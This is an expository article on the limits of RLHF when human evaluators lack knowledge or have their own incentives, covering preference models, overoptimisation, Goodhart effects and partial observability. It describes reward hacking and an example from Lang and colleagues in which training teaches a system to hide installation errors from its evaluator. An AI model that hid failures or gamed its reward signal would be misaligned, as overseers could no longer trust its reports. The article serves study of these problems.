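# Human feedback as a training signal when evaluators are outmatched or have their own aims

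## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for what they want, such as a helpful answer or a program that does what its user meant. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a fixed rule, such as the score in a video game, rewards some of the things a system tries. RLHF replaces that rule with a model trained to imitate human judgement. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually go through RLHF late in their training, after they have learned to predict text.

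Training adjusts the policy, the system's rule for choosing outputs, based on judgements from evaluators, who are people or models standing in for people. An honest evaluator may be wrong because they lack knowledge that the system has, and a competent one may misreport their judgement because a false one pays better or pushes the system in a direction they like. Either problem can make training miss its target, meaning what the developers want the outputs to be good at, whether or not anyone can measure it.

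Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari games without giving them a score. Instead, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually in three to five seconds. About an hour of these comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers had no obvious formula. OpenAI later applied the same idea to its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that evaluators preferred the outputs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The method relies on people often being able to recognise good work they could not produce or define. Much of what language models now produce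 is harder to judge than a two-second clip of a backflip.

### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicate entries from a customer list, and the model writes two versions. Program A is terse and correct. Program B has tidy comments and a confident explanation, but when two different customers share a name, it deletes one of them. An evaluator compares the programs and picks one.

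Developers ask for comparisons because people find them easier than marks out of ten. Ouyang and colleagues had evaluators rank between four and nine outputs at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. To turn such choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assigns each output a number r, its reward, and makes the chance of a choice depend only on the difference between two rewards:

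P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings determines the odds of a win. If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

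If program A is better than program B by 1 point of real quality, an evaluator who responds to quality alone picks A in 73% of comparisons. Another evaluator, just as honest, gives B 2 extra points for its polish. B then appears to lead by 1, so this evaluator picks the worse program 73% of the time. These numbers are invented, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common faults of preference data, along with the tendency of longer answers to look more helpful.

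Carelessness weakens the signal but, unlike credit for polish, doesn't reverse it. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the evaluator who responds only to quality picks A in 71% of comparisons instead of 73%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a more general version in which a reliability factor β multiplies the reward difference. As β falls towards zero, choices approach random, but the better output is still more likely to be chosen as long as β is positive.

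Next the developers fit a reward model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. They adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. If the polish-loving evaluator compared A and B a hundred times and picked B 73 times, the best-fitting gap between their scores would be ln(73/27), or about 1, in favour of B. The fit would then have correctly recovered what the evaluator responded to, including polish. In practice, the training data seldom includes the same pair many times. The reward model has to score new outputs by their similarity to old ones, so an evaluator's preference for comments can carry over to programs that no evaluator has read.

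The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding five points to every output's reward would not change its predictions. A high score therefore means only that an output is preferred to the available alternatives.

Checking whether evaluators agree would not be enough for developers to catch the error. If two evaluators each independently pick B 73% of the time, they will agree on 61% of pairs, the same rate as if they each picked A 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that their evaluators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but many papers don't report such figures. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in the methods sections of most major RLHF papers.

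### From the score to the policy

In the last step the model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. With nothing to hold it back, the policy could drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, and maximise

average reward − τ × KL(policy, starting model)

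where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and τ sets the price of that distance. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution: the best policy takes each output's old probability, multiplies it by exp(reward/τ), and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often, and the reward model scores B higher by 1. The trained policy then writes B 73% of the time when τ is 1, 88% when τ is 0.5, and over 99.99% when τ is 0.1, so a modest error in judgement can make the policy write the wrong program almost every time. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, whichever program the reward model favours. If the evaluators had put A ahead by 1, the policy would have written the correct program at those same rates. A developer who raises τ to guard against bad judgements therefore also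 weakens the effect of good ones.

A popular variant, Direct Preference Optimization, uses this exact solution to train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. This makes training much simpler, but the policy still learns from the same comparisons, including their faults.

### Who does the judging

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for their work on GPT-3 and screened them with a test. Using contracted annotators is still standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a pipeline that begins with human workers ranking outputs, and Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a developer's published document about a model's training and testing) has a section on crowd workers. These workers usually judge answers to questions someone else asked, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that an evaluator's interpretation of a question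 can differ from what the user meant.

Feedback can also come from users. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected cost to push companies towards this free source, and warned that the feedback could be biased or even poisoned. Experts can provide feedback on specialised questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends expert labels as one remedy for fluent wrong answers, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* examines experts as judges of AI for mental health, though in safety testing rather than training.

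Other models can also supply the judgements. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes two such methods, from 2022 and 2023. Constitutional AI replaces human judgements of harmfulness with a short list of written principles. The model uses the list to criticise and revise its own outputs, and developers train on the resulting comparisons. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an off-the-shelf language model picks the better of two outputs, and the method's inventors reported results on a par with human labels for summaries and dialogue. Rawat objects that the preferences then come from whatever did the labelling rather than from any sample of people. Even without these methods, the distinction between human and model judges was becoming less clear, because paid workers had begun to hand their tasks to chatbots, as Casper and colleagues noted.

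The evaluators' role also matters, and Coyne thinks developers are seldom clear about it. Evaluators may extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact, or serve as a representative panel whose decision settles the question. In the last case, an evaluator who prefers polish is not mistaken, because the panel's preference is the standard. That is reasonable for questions of tone or contested values, but much less so for judging a program that deletes customer records.

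### Four links between the target and the policy

For a program like that, where there is something to be right about, the path from target to policy has four links:

- belief: from what is good to what the evaluator believes is good
- report: from what the evaluator believes to what the evaluator reports
- combination: from many evaluators' reports to one score
- optimisation: from that score to the trained policy

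A capability gap breaks the belief link. If the customer program grows to forty thousand lines and the fault is in one of them, an evaluator who cannot find it can judge only by visible signs of quality, and B has more of those. B then wins 73% of comparisons, even though the evaluator is honest and may be working hard.

Private incentives can break the link between what evaluators believe and what they report. An evaluator might spot the fault in B within a minute and still choose B. Coyne lists, as one design decision, whether to remove annotators from the pool for giving too many unexpected answers. Under such a rule, B is the safe answer for an evaluator who wants to keep the job and expects colleagues to miss the fault. Another evaluator might choose B to steer future models towards a favourite style of commenting. B can then win 73% of comparisons again, even though the evaluators choosing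 it know about the fault.

The reward model receives identical data in all these cases, so even careful fitting will not show which step failed. The remedies have little in common, though. A tool that points out the fault helps an evaluator who could not find it, but not one who had already seen it. Better pay rules may persuade an evaluator who was protecting a job to judge honestly, but they cannot supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has.

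Some bad judgements are hard to classify as either mistaken beliefs or misreported ones. Casper and colleagues observe that developers often pay evaluators per example, which rewards cutting corners. An evaluator who skims two programs and picks the tidier one is reporting a sincere but mistaken belief, yet the ​payment scheme led to the mistake. In other cases, the evaluator may have no belief to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people asked about values often make up an answer on the spot. In the paper's data, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

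Combining evaluators' judgements can itself do harm. Coyne explains that developers may train the reward model on either the share of evaluators who chose an output or just the majority's choice. Suppose five evaluators judge each pair independently, each picks B with a probability of 73%, and the developers keep only the majority's choice. The majority then picks B 88% of the time, and the fitted gap nearly doubles, from 1 to 1.95. Voting cancels mistakes that point in different directions, but it makes an error look more certain when most evaluators lean towards it.

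### Incentives, equilibria and rules

The theory of self-interested reporting comes from economics, and its terms are easiest to learn from an example outside AI. An incentive is anything that makes one choice more rewarding than another for the person choosing, whether through money, saved effort or influence over the result. For example, suppose three colleagues want their office thermostat at 20, 21 and 24 degrees. Each enters a request between 15 and 30, and the thermostat is set to the average. Honest requests produce 21.7 degrees. If the others stay honest, the colleague who wants 24 can get 23.7 by asking for 30, and so has an incentive to exaggerate.

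The others can exaggerate too. The requests then settle at 15, 18 and 30, for an average of 21, with all three colleagues misstating the temperature they want. The two at the extremes have reached the limits of the dial and the one in the middle has exactly the temperature they wanted, so nobody can gain by changing only their own request. In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, this is an equilibrium.

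If the thermostat instead adopts the middle request, honest requests produce 21. The colleague who wants 24 gains nothing by asking for 30, since the middle request is still 21, and a request below 21 would only make the room colder. The other two can't gain by misreporting either. This rule is strategyproof, meaning that honest reporting is best for each participant whatever the others do.

Incentive compatibility, as the term is used here, is a weaker requirement. Honest reporting only has to be an equilibrium, meaning that it is each person's best choice when everyone else is honest. Suppose the office manager wants to know the temperature and pays two colleagues to read the thermometer, but only when their readings match. If one reads it honestly, the other does best to do the same. But if one writes down 20 every day without looking, the other earns most by also writing down 20, so this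 is an equilibrium too.

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce a desired result. In RLHF, the rules include how developers pay evaluators, combine their reports, and train on the combined data. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply the field's strict definition of strategyproofness to RLHF. In their model, each evaluator has a private reward function and cares how well the final policy scores on it. A training method is strategyproof if no evaluator can raise that expected score by misreporting their preferences, whatever data the others submit. Evaluators can have an incentive to misreport even when no money is involved, because their answers influence the policy.

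The definition of strategyproofness concerns how an evaluator's reports relate to their own preferences, not the quality of the program. Under a perfectly strategyproof method, the evaluator who cannot find the fault in forty thousand lines of code would still sincerely choose program B.

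## What it means for training to track its target

When evaluators sincerely choose the wrong program, training misses its target. We need a measure to tell how far it misses and whether more effort would close the gap. Let V(π) be the average quality of policy π's outputs, judged by the target's standard, and let V* be the average quality for the best policy the developers could have trained. The shortfall of π is V* − V(π). Training tracks its target as some resource grows if the shortfall goes to zero or falls below a bound stated in advance.

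A claim that training tracks its target has to specify which resource is growing and what stays fixed. This claim is stronger than saying that training helps, because a policy can keep improving while falling further behind the best available policy.

Developers can collect more judgements from each evaluator (the data limit), hire more evaluators (the crowd limit), or optimise harder against the resulting score, usually with a more capable system (the optimisation limit). Success in one limit does not imply success in the others.

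When the feedback is correct, training appears to approach its target as the data grows. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the shortfall on the penalised objective. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts, so four times as many prompts roughly halve it. If gradient ascent finds the policy in T steps, the bound gains a second term of order T^(−1/4), which more prompts cannot remove and which takes sixteen times as many steps to halve. The proof assumes that the learner is given the true reward of every response, that this reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the prompts come to cover those features as their number grows. The theorem therefore covers learning from a limited number of correct judgements, but not learning from an evaluator who gives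 credit for polish.

### More judgements and more evaluators

Suppose evaluators estimate the quality gap between programs A and B as a number. Each estimate is the true gap plus three errors: a shared error b that everyone makes, such as credit for polish; a quirk of the individual evaluator; and a slip of attention that changes from one estimate to the next. Let the quirks and slips average zero, with variances q² and s². If N evaluators give J estimates each, the average of all the estimates is off by b, plus a random error with variance

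q²/N + s²/(NJ)

Raising J removes the slips but not the quirks. If there are four evaluators and their quirks have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average will typically be off by about half a point however often they repeat the exercise. Raising N removes both the quirks and the slips, but raising J or N never changes b.

Hiring more evaluators isn't always the better choice. If a thousand evaluators all judge the same fifty pairs, they will settle those fifty pairs, but the reward model's predictions for other pairs will still be unreliable. Judgements on new pairs would help in that case. The trade-off between adding evaluators and adding pairs changes again when evaluators want to steer the result.

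The classic theorem about crowds is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. An odd number n of people answer a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) counts the ways to pick k people out of n. If p is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as n grows, and if p is below one half it falls towards 0. Eleven evaluators who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 75% of the time. With 101 of them, the figure is about 98%.

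Now suppose the same evaluators are right 60% of the time on nine-tenths of the cases and only 40% of the time on the remaining tenth, perhaps because those programs have a fault that takes hours to find. On the hard tenth, the majority of 101 evaluators is right about 2% of the time, compared with 40% for one evaluator alone. The majority's accuracy over all cases is 88%, and adding more evaluators can bring it closer to 90% but never above.

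Condorcet's formula doesn't apply to the evaluators in the example because their errors are not independent across the whole set of cases. When one evaluator gets a case wrong, the case is more likely to be a hard one, so the others are more likely to be wrong as well. A developer could easily overlook this, put the average evaluator's accuracy of 58% into the formula, and expect the majority to be right about 95% of the time with 101 evaluators and almost always with a few thousand.

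The share of hard cases may not stay at a tenth, because training changes the outputs that evaluators see. On hard cases the majority usually rewards the worse program, so a policy can increase its reward by writing more programs that fool the majority. If half of all cases become hard, the majority's accuracy approaches 50% as the crowd grows. A crowd that looks nearly perfect before training may therefore judge poorly by the end.

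### When two targets produce the same feedback

No amount of data removes an error that evaluators share. Suppose two worlds have different targets, but evaluators in both would give the same distribution of answers to every question a learner could ask. A learner here is any procedure, randomized or not, that turns feedback into a policy. Since the feedback has the same distribution in both worlds, the resulting policy does too.

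Let L₁(π) and L₂(π) be the shortfalls of policy π in the two worlds, and let D be the smallest value of L₁(π) + L₂(π) over all policies. D measures how far apart the worlds are, and it is zero if one policy is best in both. For any learning algorithm and any number of judgements, the learner's expected shortfalls in the two worlds add up to at least D, so the expected shortfall is at least D/2 in at least one of them.

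The customer-list programs make such a pair. In world 1, program B is better by 1 point and evaluators respond to quality alone. In world 2, program A is better by 1 point, but every evaluator gives B 2 extra points for polish. Evaluators pick B 73% of the time in both worlds. A policy that always writes B has a shortfall of 0 in world 1 and 1 in world 2, and these are reversed for a policy that always writes A. Writing each program half the time gives a shortfall of 0.5 in both worlds, and no learner can guarantee a smaller one.

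Developers may have good reasons to think one world is more likely. If they give world 1 a 90% chance, writing B loses them only 0.1 points on average. But a million further comparisons should leave their estimate at 90%, because every comparison is equally probable in both worlds. To change their minds, they need evidence that would differ between the two worlds, such as the results of running both programs on a list with two customers who have the same name.

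There are far too many such worlds, according to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases. Even an observer who can predict the behaviour perfectly cannot separate the two, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the same behaviour, if only a trivial planner that ignores the reward. Someone who keeps picking program B may be a competent judge who likes B, or a judge who likes A but always picks the option they like least.

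Armstrong and Mindermann then use a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted rewards. If any reward function might be the true one, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy. The familiar ambiguities in inferring rewards are milder. Adding a constant to the reward is harmless, and observers can resolve some of the other ambiguities by watching an agent that acts optimally in more environments, though this may not help if the agent is a person of unknown rationality.

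Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the standard remedy in machine learning, preferring the simplest explanation that fits, fails here. A description of what a person does, plus a statement that this is exactly what the person wants, is about as short as any account can be. The account that most people would find sensible, with real goals and a list of biases, is longer. Reversing both the goals and the planner in that account adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity cannot even determine whether the person wants an outcome or its opposite. Part of this argument is informal, since the length of a description depends on the language it is in. They conclude that inference needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they err that no observation of behaviour can supply.

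The perverse evaluator is a minor concern. The Bradley-Terry model already excludes such a person by assuming that people choose better outputs more often than worse ones, a normative assumption that nearly everybody shares. World 2 is more worrying because people often make the mistake of rewarding polish, and that assumption doesn't rule this out.

### A finite-sample bound that fails as stated

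*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) tries to turn the two-world argument into a formula for how fast the loss can shrink with more data. It is an unrefereed working paper that invites critique, and its central construction has a flaw, at least in the September 2025 version.

In the setup, evaluators have a systematic bias on a fraction α of cases. There are two worlds, called + and −, which differ only on these hard cases, and γ measures how much quality is at stake there. On a hard case, the evaluator's label favours the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in world + and ½ − ε in world −. Gaikwad concludes that after n queries the worst-case loss is at least

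(γ/4) exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε atanh(2ε)

The lower limit falls exponentially as the number of queries grows. The paper's remedy is an oracle that flags the hard cases, which lets a learner concentrate its queries there, take a majority vote, and bring the loss below any chosen level η with about ln(γ/η)/(2αε²) queries.

The learner never sees which action is better. With two actions and ε = 0.1, suppose that in world + action 1 is better on some hard case and evaluators pick it 60% of the time. In world −, where the paper's example reverses the rewards on hard cases, action 2 is better, but evaluators pick it 40% of the time and action 1 the other 60%. The learner therefore sees the same distribution of labels in both worlds. The proof bounds the divergence between the two sets of data by nακ, but here it is zero.

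The inequality still holds, but only because it is far too weak. By the two-world argument, the worst-case loss in this example is at least γ/2 for every n. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, values Gaikwad proposes for simulations, the formula gives a lower limit of about 0.4% of γ after 1,000 queries, when the true figure is 50%. The formula would badly mislead a reader who used it to judge how much data is enough.

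The oracle remedy uses a majority vote that counts how often labels favour the better action, but the learner cannot make that count without knowing which action is better. Flagging the hard cases shows the learner where evaluators go wrong, but not in which direction. The flags could still be used to send those cases to someone more reliable, and here a single correct answer on a flagged case would be enough to distinguish the two worlds. Assuming that evaluators favour the better action with probability ½ + ε in both worlds would also repair the mathematics. The labels would then differ between the worlds and the exponential bound would apply, but only to random noise, which more data corrects anyway.

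### Selecting on an imperfect score

Optimisation raises a different difficulty, even when evaluators have no bias on average. An output's score is U = V + X, where V is its quality and X is the error in the score. If developers generate N candidates and keep the one with the highest score, that output will tend to be good, but its score will also tend to overstate its quality.

If V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, an output with score u has an expected quality of u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)). When the variances are equal, V and X contribute equally to the score on average, so the expected quality is u/2. The figures below set both variances to 1.

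| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Best quality among the candidates | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 1.13 |

Selecting harder improves the output without limit, and half of every gain in score is a gain in quality. But the gap between the selected output and what a better judge could have found among the same candidates also grows, so training of this kind never tracks its target.

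Whether selecting for higher scores keeps improving quality depends partly on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate, as they do for financial returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what happens as the score required for selection rises without limit. If the errors are independent of quality and heavy-tailed, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of the selected outputs falls back to the starting model's average. This is because the score is the sum of quality and error, and an extremely high score almost certainly comes from a large error. If the errors are independent of quality and have light enough tails, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound, as it does in the table.

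The KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for diverging from its starting model, doesn't solve the heavy-tailed problem. Suppose the starting model writes some piece of text once in a million outputs, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000. A policy that writes it once in a thousand outputs raises its average score by about 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006. By comparison, moving from an even split between programs A and B to a 73% share for one of them produces a divergence of about 0.11. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, though they don't show that training would find them.

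They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 texts by a chat model looked roughly normal, though its scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for texts with extremely high scores found nothing worth exploiting, because using the best result 1% of the time would have raised average reward by only about 0.02 while adding more than 13 units of KL divergence. Both models were small by 2026 standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts.

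Light-tailed errors are not enough unless they are also independent of quality, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. Suppose quality is normally distributed with variance 1. Outputs within one point of average get scores with errors that have a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs are scored perfectly. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so an audit of average bias would find nothing wrong. But about 97% of the outputs that score above 3 are within one point of average and score that high only because of error. As the required score rises, the expected quality of the selected outputs approaches zero, which is the starting model's average.

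Real errors seem to depend on the output. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. The policy learned to apologise persistently, and training collapsed.

### Overoptimisation in experiments

Researchers call it overoptimisation when a policy's score keeps rising while its quality falls. The experiment that set the pattern was by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people, trained imperfect copies on its judgements, and optimised policies against the copies. The gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and then declined. Their fitted curve for reinforcement learning was

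R(d) = d(α − β ln d), where d = √KL

and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). At e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence, it returns to zero and the whole gain is gone.

These results prompted the obvious suggestion to remove the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested Direct Preference Optimization and related methods, which do without one, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Overoptimisation still followed the same curve closely, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the result is weak evidence for the exact formula. Correcting for answer length, which overoptimisation often affects, did not solve the problem either. According to the survey *Reward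 Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model as the policy changes slows overoptimisation, but with smaller gains each time.

What Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly was how the turning point depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer an answer. In their model, the quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a learner has M comparisons and may move a KL distance of at most K. No method of using the comparisons can then gain more than

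σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that any given response is relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number, which is also why the quality column in the table above grows so slowly.

Because the formula takes a minimum, more comparisons eventually stop helping if K is fixed, and more optimisation eventually stops helping if M is fixed. The paper recommends letting K grow with the logarithm of M. Gains come discouragingly slowly when data is the constraint, since doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

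Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of the logarithm accounted for 95 to 99% of the variation in the largest gain possible with each reward model. A plain logarithm did nearly as well, and slightly better in two of the noisy conditions, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root specifically. The trend held when noise reversed a third of the labels, but the better output was still more likely to win, so even these slow gains assume feedback without systematic error.

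How soon quality starts to decline can also depend on how capable the system being trained is. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in creative writing, using language models as judges, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, policies of up to 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when training ended, after about 460 steps. The 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130, and both then declined in quality. The 8-billion policy reached the highest peak, but it left developers much less time to stop training before quality fell.

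With judges that answered at once, larger policies did better, and weakening the penalty for straying from the starting model mostly raised quality, which was highest at the weakest penalty tested. So whether overoptimisation occurs at a given scale or penalty depends on the judge. The usual test of a judge was a poor guide to which one to use. On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size, but the policies they trained reached a lower peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons. Even among versions of one reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

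The gold judge behind these rankings is itself a model, which Raychev and colleagues trained on Reddit votes. In one of the runs it rated higher, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line. The researchers also had a different model compare outputs from the two kinds of training. It chose the output from training with the quick judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage.

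## Evaluators who see or understand less than the system

An honest evaluator can choose the wrong program for different reasons. Suppose program B deletes one of two customers who share a name, and writes every deletion to a file. If the evaluator can't open that file, the evidence is hidden. If the evaluator has the file and all forty thousand lines of code but can't tell that anything is wrong, the evidence is visible but they can't interpret it. If a colleague points out the missing customer and the evaluator still thinks B is better because its comments are tidy, the mistake comes from the evaluator's own bias.

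Letting evaluators open the file solves the problem of hidden evidence. It does little for an evaluator who can't read code, and nothing for one who cares more about tidy comments than lost customers. In practice the cases overlap, because evidence that nobody has time to read is no more useful than hidden evidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives an everyday example. Someone has to check an answer's citations to tell whether it is sourced or only looks sourced, and developers who collect preferences usually skip that expensive step.

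### Rewarding what the evaluator thinks happened

The most complete theory concerns hidden evidence. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, extend the usual model of RLHF to evaluators who see only part of what a system does. Let s be the full sequence of events, including whatever the system does out of sight, and let G(s) be its return, meaning the total reward by the evaluator's own standard. The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file. Several sequences can produce the same log, so the evaluator holds a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which gives a probability to each sequence s′ that might lie behind it. The evaluator then values the log at the average return of those sequences:

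G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over every s′

This is the apparent return. Evaluators choose between two logs by the same logistic formula as before, with apparent returns in place of true ones. The learner treats each choice as if the evaluator had judged the events themselves. Lang and colleagues prove that if comparisons are unlimited and events fully determine the logs, training favours whichever policy has the highest average apparent return.

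The evaluator in this model is honest and has sensible preferences, but doesn't know which policy produced the log. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly what the policy was and how the computer would respond to it would get the average return right, but could also judge the policy without opening the log.

The evaluator overestimates a sequence by max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimates it by max(0, G − G_obs). Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the averages of these two errors under a given policy. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a trained policy can compare badly with the best one:

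- deceptive inflation: the trained policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher average apparent return
- overjustification: the trained policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower average true return

Neither definition requires any intention to deceive. Overjustification leaves the evaluator better informed, but it can still do harm. In the paper's example, a doctoral student has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could report on last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to plan what to do next.

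The main theorem concerns a policy that training favours because it has the highest apparent return, but that doesn't have the highest true return. Compared with a policy that has the highest true return but not the highest apparent return, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any policy, average apparent return minus average true return equals E⁺ − E⁻. The favoured policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the other, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. It must therefore have a higher E⁺ (deceptive inflation), a lower E⁻ (overjustification) or both. The same reasoning applies to Direct Preference Optimization. The theorem doesn't limit the loss in true return, which could be trivial or disastrous.

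### An installation that hides its errors

Lang and colleagues give an example in which a system installs Nvidia's graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, or 5 + r if the system hides the failure, where r measures how much the evaluator dislikes the hiding. The system can hide a failure by adding a short instruction that discards error messages. The log then shows only that the drivers were installed, as it would if the system had not tried to install CUDA.

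Let p be the chance that the CUDA installation succeeds. Let h be the evaluator's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers. With r = 1, the average returns in two cases are:

| After installing the drivers | True return (p = 50%, h = 50%) | Apparent return | True return (p = 10%, h = 90%) | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
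| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the bottom row, suppose p and h are both 50%. Half the time the installation succeeds, for a total of 11. The other half, it fails and the error is hidden, for a total of −5, so the true average is 3. But when it fails, the evaluator sees a log with only the drivers and thinks it equally likely that the system stopped there (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5). The evaluator therefore values that log at −2, making the apparent average 4.5. As a result, training favors hiding errors over logging them, although logging is truly better, and this is called deceptive inflation. Whenever installing CUDA is worth attempting, training favors hiding errors if h is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here, so an evaluator who suspects a hidden failure half the time is far from suspicious enough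 to prevent it.

When p is 10%, the system should stop. But an evaluator with 90% suspicion values an innocent log at −4.4, so training favors a logged attempt that fails nine times out of ten. In this case of overjustification, the system gives up 3.5 points on average to avoid looking as though it hid something.

In a companion example with the reverse problem, the system has to install Python and then NumPy, a numerical library whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The evaluator prefers a quiet installation to a long log. But a quiet success looks the same as no attempt, and a failure prints an error, so a quiet attempt can never look better on average than no attempt. Training therefore teaches the system to skip the installation if the evaluator usually takes silence as success, or to print the long log if the evaluator usually assumes silence means the system did nothing.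 In simulations, the points where behaviour switched matched the theory exactly for CUDA, and with four exceptions for NumPy.

### What the feedback leaves open

An accurate model of what evaluators could see and what they believed can keep the learner from mistaking apparent return for true return, but the learner may still be unable to recover the true return. If two return functions have the same average for every log, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs, they lead to the same choices. As in the two-world argument, more comparisons won't distinguish them.

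Lang and colleagues describe exactly what stays ambiguous. Let **B** be the matrix that turns the return of each sequence into the evaluator's average for each log, and let **Γ** be the matrix that turns rewards for single states into returns for whole sequences. Feedback determines the return function up to an added constant and any element of

ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**

The first part, the kernel of **B**, contains every change in returns that averages to zero for every log. The second, the image of **Γ**, contains every return function that can be produced by assigning rewards to states.

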